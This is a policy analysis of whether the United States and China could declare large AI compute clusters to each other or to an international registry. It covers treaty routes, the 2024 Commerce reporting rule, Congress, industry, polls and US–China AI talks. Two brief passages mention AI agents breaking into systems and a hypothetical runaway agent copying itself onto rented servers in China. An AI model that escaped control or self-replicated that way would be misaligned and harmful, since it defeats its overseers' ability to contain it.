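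Negotiators would also have to decide how long a rental must last before it counts. Cloud customers may rent chips for only hours, and nobody could register them all. But a tenant with 100,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days, so a rule that covered only rentals longer than three months would miss it. A limit in chip-days, the number of chips multiplied by the number of days, would be better. On the same assumptions, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 2.9 million chip-days, whether the tenant uses 100,000 chips for a month or 300,000 for ten days. The rule should add up all contracts with the same ultimate parent, so that a company can't avoid the limit by dividing a rental among its subsidiaries. The US Commerce Department's November rule on remote access already uses a customer's ultimate parent to identify Chinese customers.

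## Whether Congress, industry and voters would accept a binding duty

Private companies own most American clusters. A president who promised Beijing or an international body a list of those clusters would need a lawful way to make the companies supply the data. Beijing would also want reason to think the next president would keep the promise.

### Four ways to commit the United States

| Route | Who must approve | Could it make private owners report? | How a later president could end it |
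|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president and two-thirds of the senators present | Usually only with a separate statute | Withdraw from the treaty, though the statute would stay in force |
| Congressional-executive agreement | The president, a House majority and, in practice, 60 senators | Yes, the law approving the agreement can also create the duty | Withdraw from the agreement, though the law would stay in force |
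| Executive agreement | The president | Only under powers that existing statutes already give | Withdraw and cancel the reporting rule |
| Political commitment | The president | Only under powers that existing statutes already give | Stop complying |

A treaty is the hardest option to secure. It needs 67 Senate votes if all 100 senators take part. On election night in November 2026, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans* (Scripps News, 2026) reported at least 51 seats for the Democrats, and the next morning Hashim thought they might end up with 56 (*What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). On those counts, a treaty would need 11 to 16 Republican votes even if every Democrat voted yes. The Senate also can't begin the process, because the president negotiates treaties and decides whether to submit them.

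Ratification alone would probably not bind the companies. American courts enforce a treaty against private parties only if its terms take effect as domestic law without further legislation, and a reporting duty with penalties would almost certainly need a statute. For example, the Senate consented to the chemical weapons treaty in 1997, but Congress did not pass the law implementing it until 1998.

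A congressional-executive agreement combines the two steps in one ordinary law. Congress approved the 1972 interim agreement on American and Soviet missiles this way. Most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, so the Democrats would need four Republicans if they hold 56 seats and nine if they hold 51. The president could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each house, or 290 representatives if all 435 vote. Hashim thought the Democrats might win at most 261 House seats.

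A president can make an executive agreement alone, but since 1961 American law has required a treaty or an act of Congress for any commitment to limit the country's armaments in a militarily significant way. A registry wouldn't limit anything, so a president could argue that the law doesn't apply. That argument would be much harder to make for a cap on training.

A political commitment has no legal force, but Congress may still want a say in it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was such a commitment, and Congress passed a law that year giving itself time to review it. The law still applies, and in 2026 a senator quoted in the Congressional Record reminded colleagues that Trump would have to submit any new nuclear agreement with Iran for review. Congress could pass a similar law for an AI agreement with China, though review is a weak barrier. In 2015, opponents of the Iran deal had a majority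 in the Senate but not the 60 votes they needed to bring a resolution of disapproval to a final vote. The deal went ahead, and Trump abandoned it in 2018.

Treaties are less permanent than they look. George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and Trump left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, both without a Senate vote. The domestic statute would be the most durable part of an American commitment, since only Congress can repeal it. But a statute that outlived the agreement would reassure Beijing very little, because companies would keep reporting to the US government, which would stop passing the reports on.

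### The reporting rule that Washington never finished

The United States has already tried to collect this information for its own use. On January 26, 2024, under President Biden's Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning powerful AI models. That September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024).

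Under the proposal, a company would have had to notify the department each quarter if it had acquired a cluster above the threshold or planned to do so within six months. It would then have had 30 days to answer the department's questions. The proposal kept the order's threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the minimum network speed to 300 gigabits per second. It did not specify the type of arithmetic. About 50,000 H100s would reach the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic, half the number needed in 16-bit.

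The paperwork was too light to be the obstacle. The department thought that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters, and estimated that reporting would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Spread over 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time.

Timing was a bigger problem. Public comments closed on October 11, 2024, less than four weeks before the presidential election, and the department had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the underlying order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. A foreign government deciding how much to rely on an American reporting duty would notice that this one ended when the president who created it left office.

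A later administration could revive the rule, because its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law from 1950. The act lets the president demand records and inspect premises in order to study whether American industry can support national defense. Using that power to fill an international registry would raise three problems:

- The act prohibits the government from disclosing what companies report unless the president finds that withholding it would be "contrary to the national defense". A president would have to make that finding in order to hand site-level data to China.
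- A company could argue in court that compiling a list for a foreign body is not a study of American industry.
- Most of the act, including this power, expires unless Congress renews it from time to time.

National totals would be easier to release because they need not reveal any one company's figures. A total for the largest size band might still reveal them if only one or two companies had clusters that big.

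The rule also covered a different set of clusters from the one a registry would need. It applied to American citizens and companies, including their foreign branches, and to individuals in the United States. An American company would have had to report a cluster it owned in Malaysia. If states declare the clusters on their own territory, Washington would need reports from the owner of every cluster in the country, including any foreign company without an American subsidiary.

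### What members of Congress have asked for

Before Xi visited Washington in September 2026, 17 senators wrote to Trump asking for a formal agreement with China on the development, testing and use of frontier AI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* says they wanted "technological verification of any agreed upon terms". IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) adds that all 17 were Democrats and that they asked Trump to consider a mutual pause.

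Twenty-nine House Democrats signed a letter asking for shared red lines, a crisis channel, action against the spread of advanced AI to third parties, and contact between researchers (House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats, *Meeks, Bera, Jacobs Lead 26 Democrats in Urging AI Diplomacy with China*, 2026). One of them, Representative Yassamin Ansari, had circulated her own letter urging Trump to lead an international effort on AI rules (Gold, *House Democrat pushes global effort on AI rules*, 2026).

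None of this amounts to support for declaring clusters. The senators' request for verification comes closer than the rest, since it is hard to verify limits on AI development without knowing where the chips are. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, went a little further and called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards", but did not say what inspectors would look at.

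The most ambitious bill comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require that department to help the State Department pursue international agreements on a ban. Casar said some people, including some in the tech industry, opposed a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. If they are sincere, an agreement that let others verify China's compliance would remove their main objection.

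Bills with sponsors from both parties are narrower. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, lists three:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal want a federal program to assess and monitor AI systems.
- Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would require a "kill switch" that a person can activate.
- Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act.

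All three are mainly about AI systems rather than the buildings that house them. According to GCSP, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026 defined the most powerful systems partly by a computing threshold comparable to 10²⁶ FLOP. Like any threshold for training runs, it would miss clusters used only to run models for users.

No resolution endorsing an AI agreement with China appears to have come before either house of Congress. Bipartisan Senate resolutions on China have focused on rivalry. *Senate Resolution 716* (2026), which seven Democrats and nine Republicans introduced in April, calls China the "foremost rival and strategic competitor of the United States". In November 2025 the Democrat Chris Coons and the Republican Tom Cotton proposed a resolution on keeping advanced chips from China and preserving American "primacy in artificial intelligence", according to Roll Call's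 *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (2025).

### Companies and campaign money

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI have already agreed to let the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their advanced models, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Those arrangements are voluntary, and the information stays within the government. Even so, many people in the industry are uncomfortable with the classified model tests that Trump's executive order of June 2026 set up, and some fear that voluntary review will turn into licensing. They would probably fear the same of a registry, and also worry that a foreign government would read it.

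Cluster owners would have commercial objections too. The 2024 proposal covered companies' plans for the next six months, which competitors would want to know. Cloud providers would not want entries to name their tenants. Nvidia and other chip makers might dislike any list that let customers and rivals work out who had bought what. Strict confidentiality would address most of these concerns if companies trusted the people keeping the list. Owners of the largest sites have less left to protect, because so much about those sites is already public.

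Campaign spending shows what some investors and executives think of regulation in general. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) identifies Leading the Future as the main pro-industry network of political action committees (PACs). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna together gave $25 million. The network argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should override state AI laws.

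Brockman has since joined Sam Altman in calling for limits on AI's capabilities. A donor may not agree with everything a PAC does, and Brockman may have changed his mind. But his record shows that an executive's support for limits in principle is poor evidence of how his money will affect a particular bill.

By November 6, PACs that favored AI safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds had outspent the industry's side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Leading the Future, a pro-industry PAC, lost in South Carolina, which Hashim calls the only competitive race it entered. Members of Congress now have less reason to fear the industry's money, although neither side campaigned on an international registry.

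Because the network wants a single federal law, Congress could offer one in exchange for a duty to report large clusters. Companies that want relief from state rules might accept. The reports would give the federal government the domestic data it lacks, and a later president could decide whether to share any of it.

### What voters were asked

Americans clearly want the government to do more about AI, but polls provide much less evidence about whether they would want it to do so together with China.

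AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presents a September 2026 survey of American adults. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

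In an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, published as *Trump and AI* (2026), 76% chose safety and 12% chose innovation when asked, "Which do you prioritize most when it comes to AI?" The margin of error was four points. Among Republicans, 73% chose safety. Safety was easy to choose because the question mentioned no downside to it. Respondents might have answered differently if the alternative had been staying ahead of China.

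Neither set of results covers an agreement with China, an international body or a list of clusters. The AP-NORC figures are mildly encouraging for supporters of an agreement, since voters put human control well ahead of competition with China. But someone who thinks competing with China is unimportant may still not want to send it the locations of American data centers.

Opposition to data centers is a separate matter. Voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, by Gage's count. In an NBC exit poll that she cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't separate voters who were thinking about AI policy from those thinking about a data center near their home. Hashim thinks AI decided few votes outside local races and ballot measures.

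Local opposition to data centers could make a registry either easier or harder to accept. Residents who fight a data center usually want to know who owns it and how much power it will use, and once those facts are public, a government loses little by declaring them. But Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of planned growth in American data center capacity. If American construction slowed that much while China's continued, officials who want to protect the American lead would be even less willing to accept new obligations. IFP regards broad bans as the sort of badly reasoned policy that could follow if the government fails to prepare for serious risks.

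### Would a Democratic Congress make a commitment likelier?

Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a strong AI law in the first few months of 2027, with safety standards and mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because the president hates losing and the companies will tone down their opposition. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026), Trahan argues that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to act.

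There are reasons to expect less. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) point out in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that the Democrats who won are of many different types and agree on little about AI, and that pressure to deliver results is likely to divide them. Trump would also have to change his position a lot, since in September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

Even if Hashim is right, he is predicting a domestic law. Congress cannot negotiate with Beijing, and a president who doesn't want an agreement can decline to seek one. Congress alone could at most remove a practical obstacle by requiring companies to report their clusters, which would give a future president the data to keep a promise to declare them. None of the leading bills is known to include such a requirement, but a sponsor could add one in a paragraph by copying the text of the 2024 rule.

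A more pessimistic forecast is that hostility to China in both parties will block a commitment whoever governs. The joint resolutions support this forecast, as does the requirement that two-thirds of the Senate approve a treaty. Even if the Democrats do hold 56 seats, 34 Republicans could defeat a treaty.

But the Senate has approved arms control with a hostile rival before. In 1988, when the Soviet Union was still the main adversary of the United States, it voted 93 to 5 for the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which gave Soviet inspectors access to American sites. Some people who take a hard line on China would accept an AI agreement on similar terms. In June 2025 a witness told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that America should out-compete Beijing "commercially and militarily", but that with proper verification "maybe there could be a deal" on superintelligence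 (written testimony in Beall (2025)). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who thinks the Sanders–Casar ban goes too far, has called for an "enforceable, verifiable" deal between Trump and Xi.

Shared hostility to China has not reliably produced laws against it either. Legislators who agree that China is a rival can still disagree about what to do. The Office of Senator Banks (2026) reported in June that two bills to control exports of AI chips had broad support in both parties but that neither had become law.

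The pessimistic forecast seems right about a treaty in the next two years but too strong about everything else. Trump could make an executive agreement or a political commitment without a vote in Congress, and if he wanted a treaty, he would have a better chance than most Democrats of winning Republican senators' votes. At present, his own opposition to international control of AI is a bigger obstacle than the views of Congress. That could reverse after 2028, because a Democratic president might want an agreement more but would face Republicans with strong incentives to call it a gift to Beijing.

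### Resistance inside China

China's leaders don't face hostile votes. The legislature ratified the agreement on the World AI Cooperation Organization less than four months after China signed it, and no election will replace Xi with an opponent. Resistance would come from ministries, the armed forces and companies, mostly in private.

Asia Society's analysis suggests that the Chinese officials who would negotiate a declaration could not order anyone to complete it. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but lacks the rank, budget and technical staff to direct the agencies that matter. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans computing infrastructure, while the industry ministry and the agency that oversees state-owned companies, under a different vice premier, influence hardware standards and procurement. The commerce ministry has more leverage than the foreign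 ministry because it runs export controls, but the NDRC can overrule it in sensitive cases.

The People's Liberation Army's science and technology commission runs its own groups in cities such as Chongqing, Xi'an and Shenzhen to look for commercial technology with military uses. A civilian ministry could hardly declare a cluster that the army used, or admit inspectors to it, without the army's agreement. The Pentagon would also object to declaring its clusters, but the civilian agencies that negotiate for the United States at least have a public process for overruling it. In China, only Xi and the few people around him could settle such a dispute.

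The National Data Administration, which Beijing set up in 2023, has made a milder request of Chinese companies by trying to inventory the data they hold. Companies reportedly resisted its early efforts because the data are commercially valuable. A list of chips would be simpler to compile than a list of data, but a company with smuggled chips would have more to fear from answering honestly.

Xi could probably overcome this resistance if he cared enough, as Beijing has done in campaigns against pollution and corruption. Domestic resistance is therefore less of a barrier to signing an agreement in China than in the United States, but perhaps more of a barrier to carrying it out. An American refusal would be visible in a failed vote or a lawsuit, whereas a Chinese ministry or company that disliked the duty could send in an incomplete list, and the foreign ministry might not know.

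## What official and unofficial US–China talks have produced

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI on and off since 2024, which presidents and senior officials can do without a vote in Congress. Supporters of these talks often expect officials to start with accidents and safety tests, get to know each other, and eventually share information they would not share at first. The public record shows no sign that computing power has been on an agenda or that the two governments have agreed on how to measure it. The closest they have come to promising to report on it is a September 2026 promise to set up a channel for AI incidents, which concerns what models do and not the chips they run on.

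### One round of talks and one sentence in 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place once, in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the foreign ministry led the Chinese one. The delegations also included officials from the US Commerce Department and China's National Development and Reform Commission, agencies that could have discussed clusters in some detail.

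The United States and China issued no joint text after their first round of talks on AI. In its account, the US called the discussion candid and constructive, and said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. In its own account, China objected to American restrictions on its AI industry and supported a leading role for the UN. As far as the public accounts show, hardware came up only as a Chinese grievance. In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round at a suitable time, but they had not held it by the time Biden left office in January 2025.

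After Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, both governments' accounts said that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This is still the clearest commitment on AI that both governments have put in writing, and it came without a second round of expert talks. It also required little of either government. The United States had announced the same policy for its own weapons in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match it. Neither side had to reveal anything about its nuclear command systems.

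### Beijing and Washington, 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. On the flight home, Trump told reporters they had talked about "possibly working together for guardrails", according to QOSHE's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails with Xi* (2026). Asked which guardrails, he said the ones "that we talk about all the time". The technology news site TNW reported that Nvidia's H200 chips were also on the agenda and that the talks did not produce the signed text observers were waiting for.

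The trade negotiators took the next step on September 20, when Vice-Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in a single sentence at the end of a short report on trade. Bessent called the talks a success, according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Bessent had focused on creating a channel for AI incidents.

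Xi's state visit to Washington followed within days. The White House published its text, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25, and China's State Council published its own version the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes the two passages on AI side by side, and they are almost the same. In both, the governments announce a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

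The White House and State Council texts differ in two places. The White House wrote that the next exchange would occur "by November 2026", while the State Council wrote "in November 2026". The White House also called the subject "super intelligence", and the State Council called it AI. Since Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, the Super Intelligence Dialogue is not specifically about the smarter-than-human systems that the MIRI draft treaty would ban. The difference in names is trivial in itself, but it is a reason for caution about anything only one government says the other has accepted. Berkowitz reports that, according to the White House, the two sides had agreed to use the new term, but within a day Beijing had published a text that didn't use it.

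Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, although the Dialogue was new. The two governments may have counted the New York conversation as the first.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. It found no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. On September 28, Beijing called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to the headline of The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

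### Shenzhen, November 2026

In a speech on November 10, Bessent set out what he wanted from the next meeting. The Dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping humans in charge of them. He said the governments had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents, but only that he expected an exchange on testing.

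Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19 for about an hour (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). They had to cover trade, Iran and Taiwan as well as AI. In the Xinhua account edited by Xiong, Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against the security risks of AI and keep it under human control. Trump asks for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". The account doesn't mention the Dialogue, the incident channel or testing. According to the account, the two sides will draw up an action plan for the whole relationship, which could include AI.

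Bessent is the only source for the meeting's best-known result, an agreement on military AI. In a television interview the next day, reported by AsiaOne, he described it in three ways: humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a human being involved. The first version would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the other two would not. Xinhua reports that Xi expressed a general wish for human control, but it reports no agreement about military decisions. The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but it was firmer because both governments published it.

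The report of "minimum guardrails" is weaker still. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) attributes the phrase to an NBC interview in which Trump reportedly said that he and Xi thought it good "to have at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The article was probably translated from Japanese, since it converts dollar figures into yen and words a line from Trump's summit speech differently from English-language reports. "Minimum guardrails" may therefore not be exactly what Trump said. Neither Xinhua nor Bessent mentions such an agreement. Even if the quotation is accurate, the two leaders agreed on very little, because they had not discussed what "minimum" meant.

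| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Intelligence Dialogue | Exchange of views on risks and benefits, next "by" November | The same, as the AI Dialogue, next "in" November | Who leads it and what is on the agenda |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident and who answers |
| Testing practice | Bessent expected an exchange | Absent from Xinhua's account of Shenzhen | Whether Beijing has agreed |
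| Military decisions | Bessent reported an agreement | Xi called for human control of AI in general | Which decisions it covers |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Trump, in a reported interview | Absent from Xinhua's account of Shenzhen | What they are |

### Who runs the Dialogue, and whether it has met

The Dialogue's next exchange was still due on November 17, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). November is now over, and neither government appears to have announced that the exchange took place. Officials may have met quietly, or they may have decided that the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen met the deadline. If they did decide that, the Dialogue has so far consisted of a few minutes of discussion in meetings about other subjects.

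Neither government seems to have named anyone to lead it. In practice, Bessent has spoken for the American side, and He Lifeng led the Chinese side in New York. In Geneva, diplomats and security officials were in charge. The change could make a declaration easier, because China's foreign ministry could not order other agencies to supply data on clusters. He Lifeng, a vice-premier who ran the National Development and Reform Commission until 2023, would have a better chance of getting it.

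The disadvantage is that the officials handling the AI talks also handle chips and tariffs. In their Brookings proposal, Mark MacCarthy and Carl Schonander wanted to keep export controls out of the AI talks. In the interview where he announced the agreement on military AI, Bessent defended the limits on Chinese access to American chips and called American technological leadership the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. With one official responsible for both subjects, a trade of chips for transparency is at least possible to negotiate, but a quarrel over chips could also end the AI talks.

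Clusters and verification do not appear in any of these accounts of the 2026 meetings. Seventeen Democratic senators had asked Trump before the September summit for an agreement with technological verification, but the summit produced an exchange of views. Bessent wanted to prevent a misunderstanding, which is also the reason MIRI's researchers give for an early, confidential exchange of data center locations. But he applied the idea to testing practice and incident alerts, which would not show Beijing how fast American computing power is growing.

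### What an alert would disclose

The incident channel is the only product of the talks that would require each government to tell the other something it might prefer to hide. According to EconoTimes, Bessent wants each government to be able to warn the other quickly when one of its models is involved in a serious incident, but neither has told the public who would receive the warnings or what would happen after one. Berkowitz notes that nobody has said which incidents are serious enough to require a warning.

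Suppose an American company loses control of an AI agent, and the agent copies itself onto rented servers in China. A useful warning would have to include how to recognize the agent and roughly how many chips it needs to run, so that Chinese officials would know which data centers to search. The Chinese government would then want a current list of its own large clusters and someone to call at each. The US government would need the same if an incident started in China. The channel could so give both governments a reason to build the domestic inventories that any declaration depends on, without either sending its inventory abroad.

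This is possible, but neither government has announced it. An alert would reveal only what the sender chose to include, and only after something had gone wrong. The sender would also have to know about the incident, which depends on companies reporting it.

Having a channel does not guarantee that either government will use it. The American and Chinese defense ministries have had a direct telephone link since 2008. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defense ministers the same day, and Beijing declined. Chinese officials have tended to see crisis channels as a reward for good relations, while American officials want them most when relations are bad. An AI channel would face the same difficulty. Governments would also have a reason not to report a runaway model, because doing so would admit that one of their leading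 companies had failed and give their rival a chance to blame them in public.

At a panel in Washington in October, Kyle Chan of Brookings proposed a more modest first step, "selective sharing", in which each side offers limited information about incidents, at first perhaps only what is already public, before anyone negotiates what must be disclosed. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) quotes him as calling this a "piecemeal solution" to build on. It would be easy to begin and could be applied to hardware, since much about the largest clusters is also public. But a government that chooses what to share will choose what makes it look good, and discussing public information gives the other side no practice in handling secrets.

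### What the unofficial talks have proposed

Experts who don't represent their governments have gone much further in their own meetings, which are known as Track II dialogues, or Track 1.5 if officials also take part. The most relevant are the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin helped start in 2023. The participants issued four statements between then and July 2025.

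| Meeting | Registration or reporting | Verification | Large clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, England, October 2023 | National registers of powerful models | Independent audits of developers | Governments should monitor large data centers |
| Beijing, March 2024 | National registers of models and training runs above set thresholds | International audits of national rules | Covered only through training runs |
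| Venice, September 2024 | Model registration and incident reporting agreed between states | Research on checking claims by developers and, later, by states | Covered only through training runs |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety authorities share information about risks | Red lines that others can verify | None |

In 2023, well-known Chinese scientists signed a text that asked governments to monitor large data centers at the national level. The Venice statement went furthest toward an international duty, because its signatories hoped that verification methods might eventually let states check one another's declarations of significant training runs. A state would have to disclose something about its hardware to make such a declaration believable, but the signatories did not ask for a list of clusters. None of the four statements proposes an international registry of clusters.

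Data centers appear in the first statement but not in the last, which concentrates on what AI systems do. The change may reflect the participants' main interest, since most are computer scientists worried about deception and loss of control. It may also reflect what Chinese participants felt comfortable signing in Shanghai while export controls were contentious. No public evidence shows which explanation is right.

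Brookings and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a dialogue on AI in military affairs since 2019. Retired general John Allen and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, initially led it. Participants have discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and, after about five years, published a shared glossary of AI terms. A registry of AI clusters would need similar work on definitions, though the glossary was not written for that purpose. Both governments would have to mean the same thing by "cluster" when they file figures, and existing proposals define the word in several incompatible ways.

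Companies have also taken part in unofficial talks. The Financial Times reported in January 2024 that people from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian company Cohere had met Chinese experts in Geneva twice during 2023. The company participants would know how a declaration would burden a developer, but the meetings were about safety research, and the reports do not mention any discussion of declaring hardware.

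### Whether governments listened

Official texts are hard to trace to unofficial ones. The most plausible case is the Lima statement, because American and Chinese experts had discussed keeping humans in charge of nuclear weapons well before their presidents did. But American diplomats were also pressing Beijing for the same sentence through official channels, and that pressure might have been enough. The experts may have helped Chinese officials see the proposal as harmless, which would matter but leave no written record.

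The incident channel resembles the incident reporting that the Venice signatories proposed two years earlier, but the break-ins by OpenAI's agents explain it at least as well. The break-ins happened two months before Bessent went to New York, and a hotline is usually the first measure governments consider after a scare.

The talks left no comparable trace in policy on computing power. The scientists' calls for registers of training runs and for monitoring data centers have been public since 2023 and 2024, and prominent Chinese figures signed them, but none of China's four main texts on global AI governance took up the idea. The American requirement to report large clusters came from Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023, less than two weeks after the Ditchley Park meeting, so officials must have drafted it before the meeting.

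Chan told the October panel that an official dialogue matters because it brings "buy-in from Beijing". Unofficial talks have limited reach partly because they lack this buy-in, and Chinese officials and scholars need a signal from the country's leaders before they can engage seriously. Track II participants can't give that signal, but they can prepare a proposal for when it comes.

### Habit or cover

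The Cold War offers some support for the view that communication channels lead to disclosure. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963. When they began negotiating limits on strategic weapons in 1969, Soviet diplomats worked from American figures for Soviet forces, and a Soviet general complained that the Americans were telling his civilian colleagues too much. By 1979 the two countries had agreed on weapons counts as part of the SALT II treaty, and START I added exact locations in 1991. Years of meetings between the same officials plausibly helped make these disclosures possible.

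It took 16 years to get from the hotline to the first agreed numbers, and 28 to get to the sites. For much of that time the two governments were also negotiating limits, and they needed the numbers to make sense of them. The US–China Dialogue is not negotiating limits. Matt Sheehan, who spoke on the same panel as Chan, thinks the best near-term outcome is something "short of cooperation". James Lewis, who has negotiated with China and is now at the Center for European Policy Analysis, was asked whether arms control was a suitable model at this stage and said "the short answer is no". One of his reasons was that the data such negotiations require do not exist. That explains why negotiators can't begin with limits, but a modest exchange of cluster data would be one way to supply what he says is missing.

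The United States' experience with China is less encouraging than its experience with the Soviet Union. In 2014 the two countries' defense ministries agreed to notify each other of major military activities. The first type of notification covered strategy papers and other official announcements, which are mostly public anyway. More than a decade later, the two countries still do not exchange figures on their forces under the arrangement.

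Some evidence also supports the opposite reading, that dialogue lets both governments look responsible while giving up almost nothing. When Trump agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, his administration tightened the rules on Chinese access to advanced chips. Beijing praised the Dialogue but has not said publicly what it would report through it. A vague agreement can also reduce the pressure to do more. The administration can now tell members of Congress who asked for verified limits that the two countries are talking, and the leaders can announce the same dialogue again in Miami.

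But "cover" implies that the governments are hiding a refusal, and neither has been asked to accept anything. No public account shows officials from either country asking the other for a list of its clusters. The talks have also survived events that might have ended them. Chinese officials broke off nuclear consultations in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but the Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new chip rule and the scandal over Nvidia's chief executive. Bessent said the spying allegations never came up there. Talks that last through a bad month have some value, although these have depended heavily on two leaders who like to be seen together.

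So far, talks have produced agreement where both governments already favored the policy or feared the same accident, as with nuclear launch decisions and runaway AI models. Their concerns about computing power differ, because American officials want to know where smuggled chips went and Chinese officials want export controls lifted. More meetings could make a bargain over these demands easier to discuss, but someone would have to put it on the agenda first.

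## What the two countries already declare to international bodies

The United States and China already report some sensitive assets to international bodies, which weakens the objection that great powers would never declare their AI clusters to one. Both report private chemical plants to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons every year and let its inspectors in. They also file reports on biological research, civilian nuclear facilities and arms sales. Unlike the American–Soviet exchanges of missile data, these reports go to bodies with many members, as would declarations to a global registry of AI clusters.

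### Chemical plants

The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, because most of the sites that governments declare under it belong to private companies. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of their ingredients also go into pesticides, plastics and medicines, so governments declare these ingredients rather than ban them. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs the system, reminded members in *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026) that they must declare relevant chemicals and facilities every year.

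The treaty sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains chemical weapons agents and their closest ingredients, Schedule 2 contains ingredients with limited commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in large quantities. Members also declare plants that make other organic chemicals. Inspectors concentrate on the plants closest to weapons work, as the figures in the table from OPCW (2025) show.

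| Type of plant | Declarable | Open to inspection | Inspected in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 28 | 11 (39%) |
| Schedule 2 | 457 | 229 | 42 (18%) |
| Schedule 3 | 400 | 374 | 10 (3%) |
| Other organic chemicals | 4,617 | 4,441 | 137 (3%) |

At the 2024 rate, a plant in the last row would get a visit about once every 32 years.

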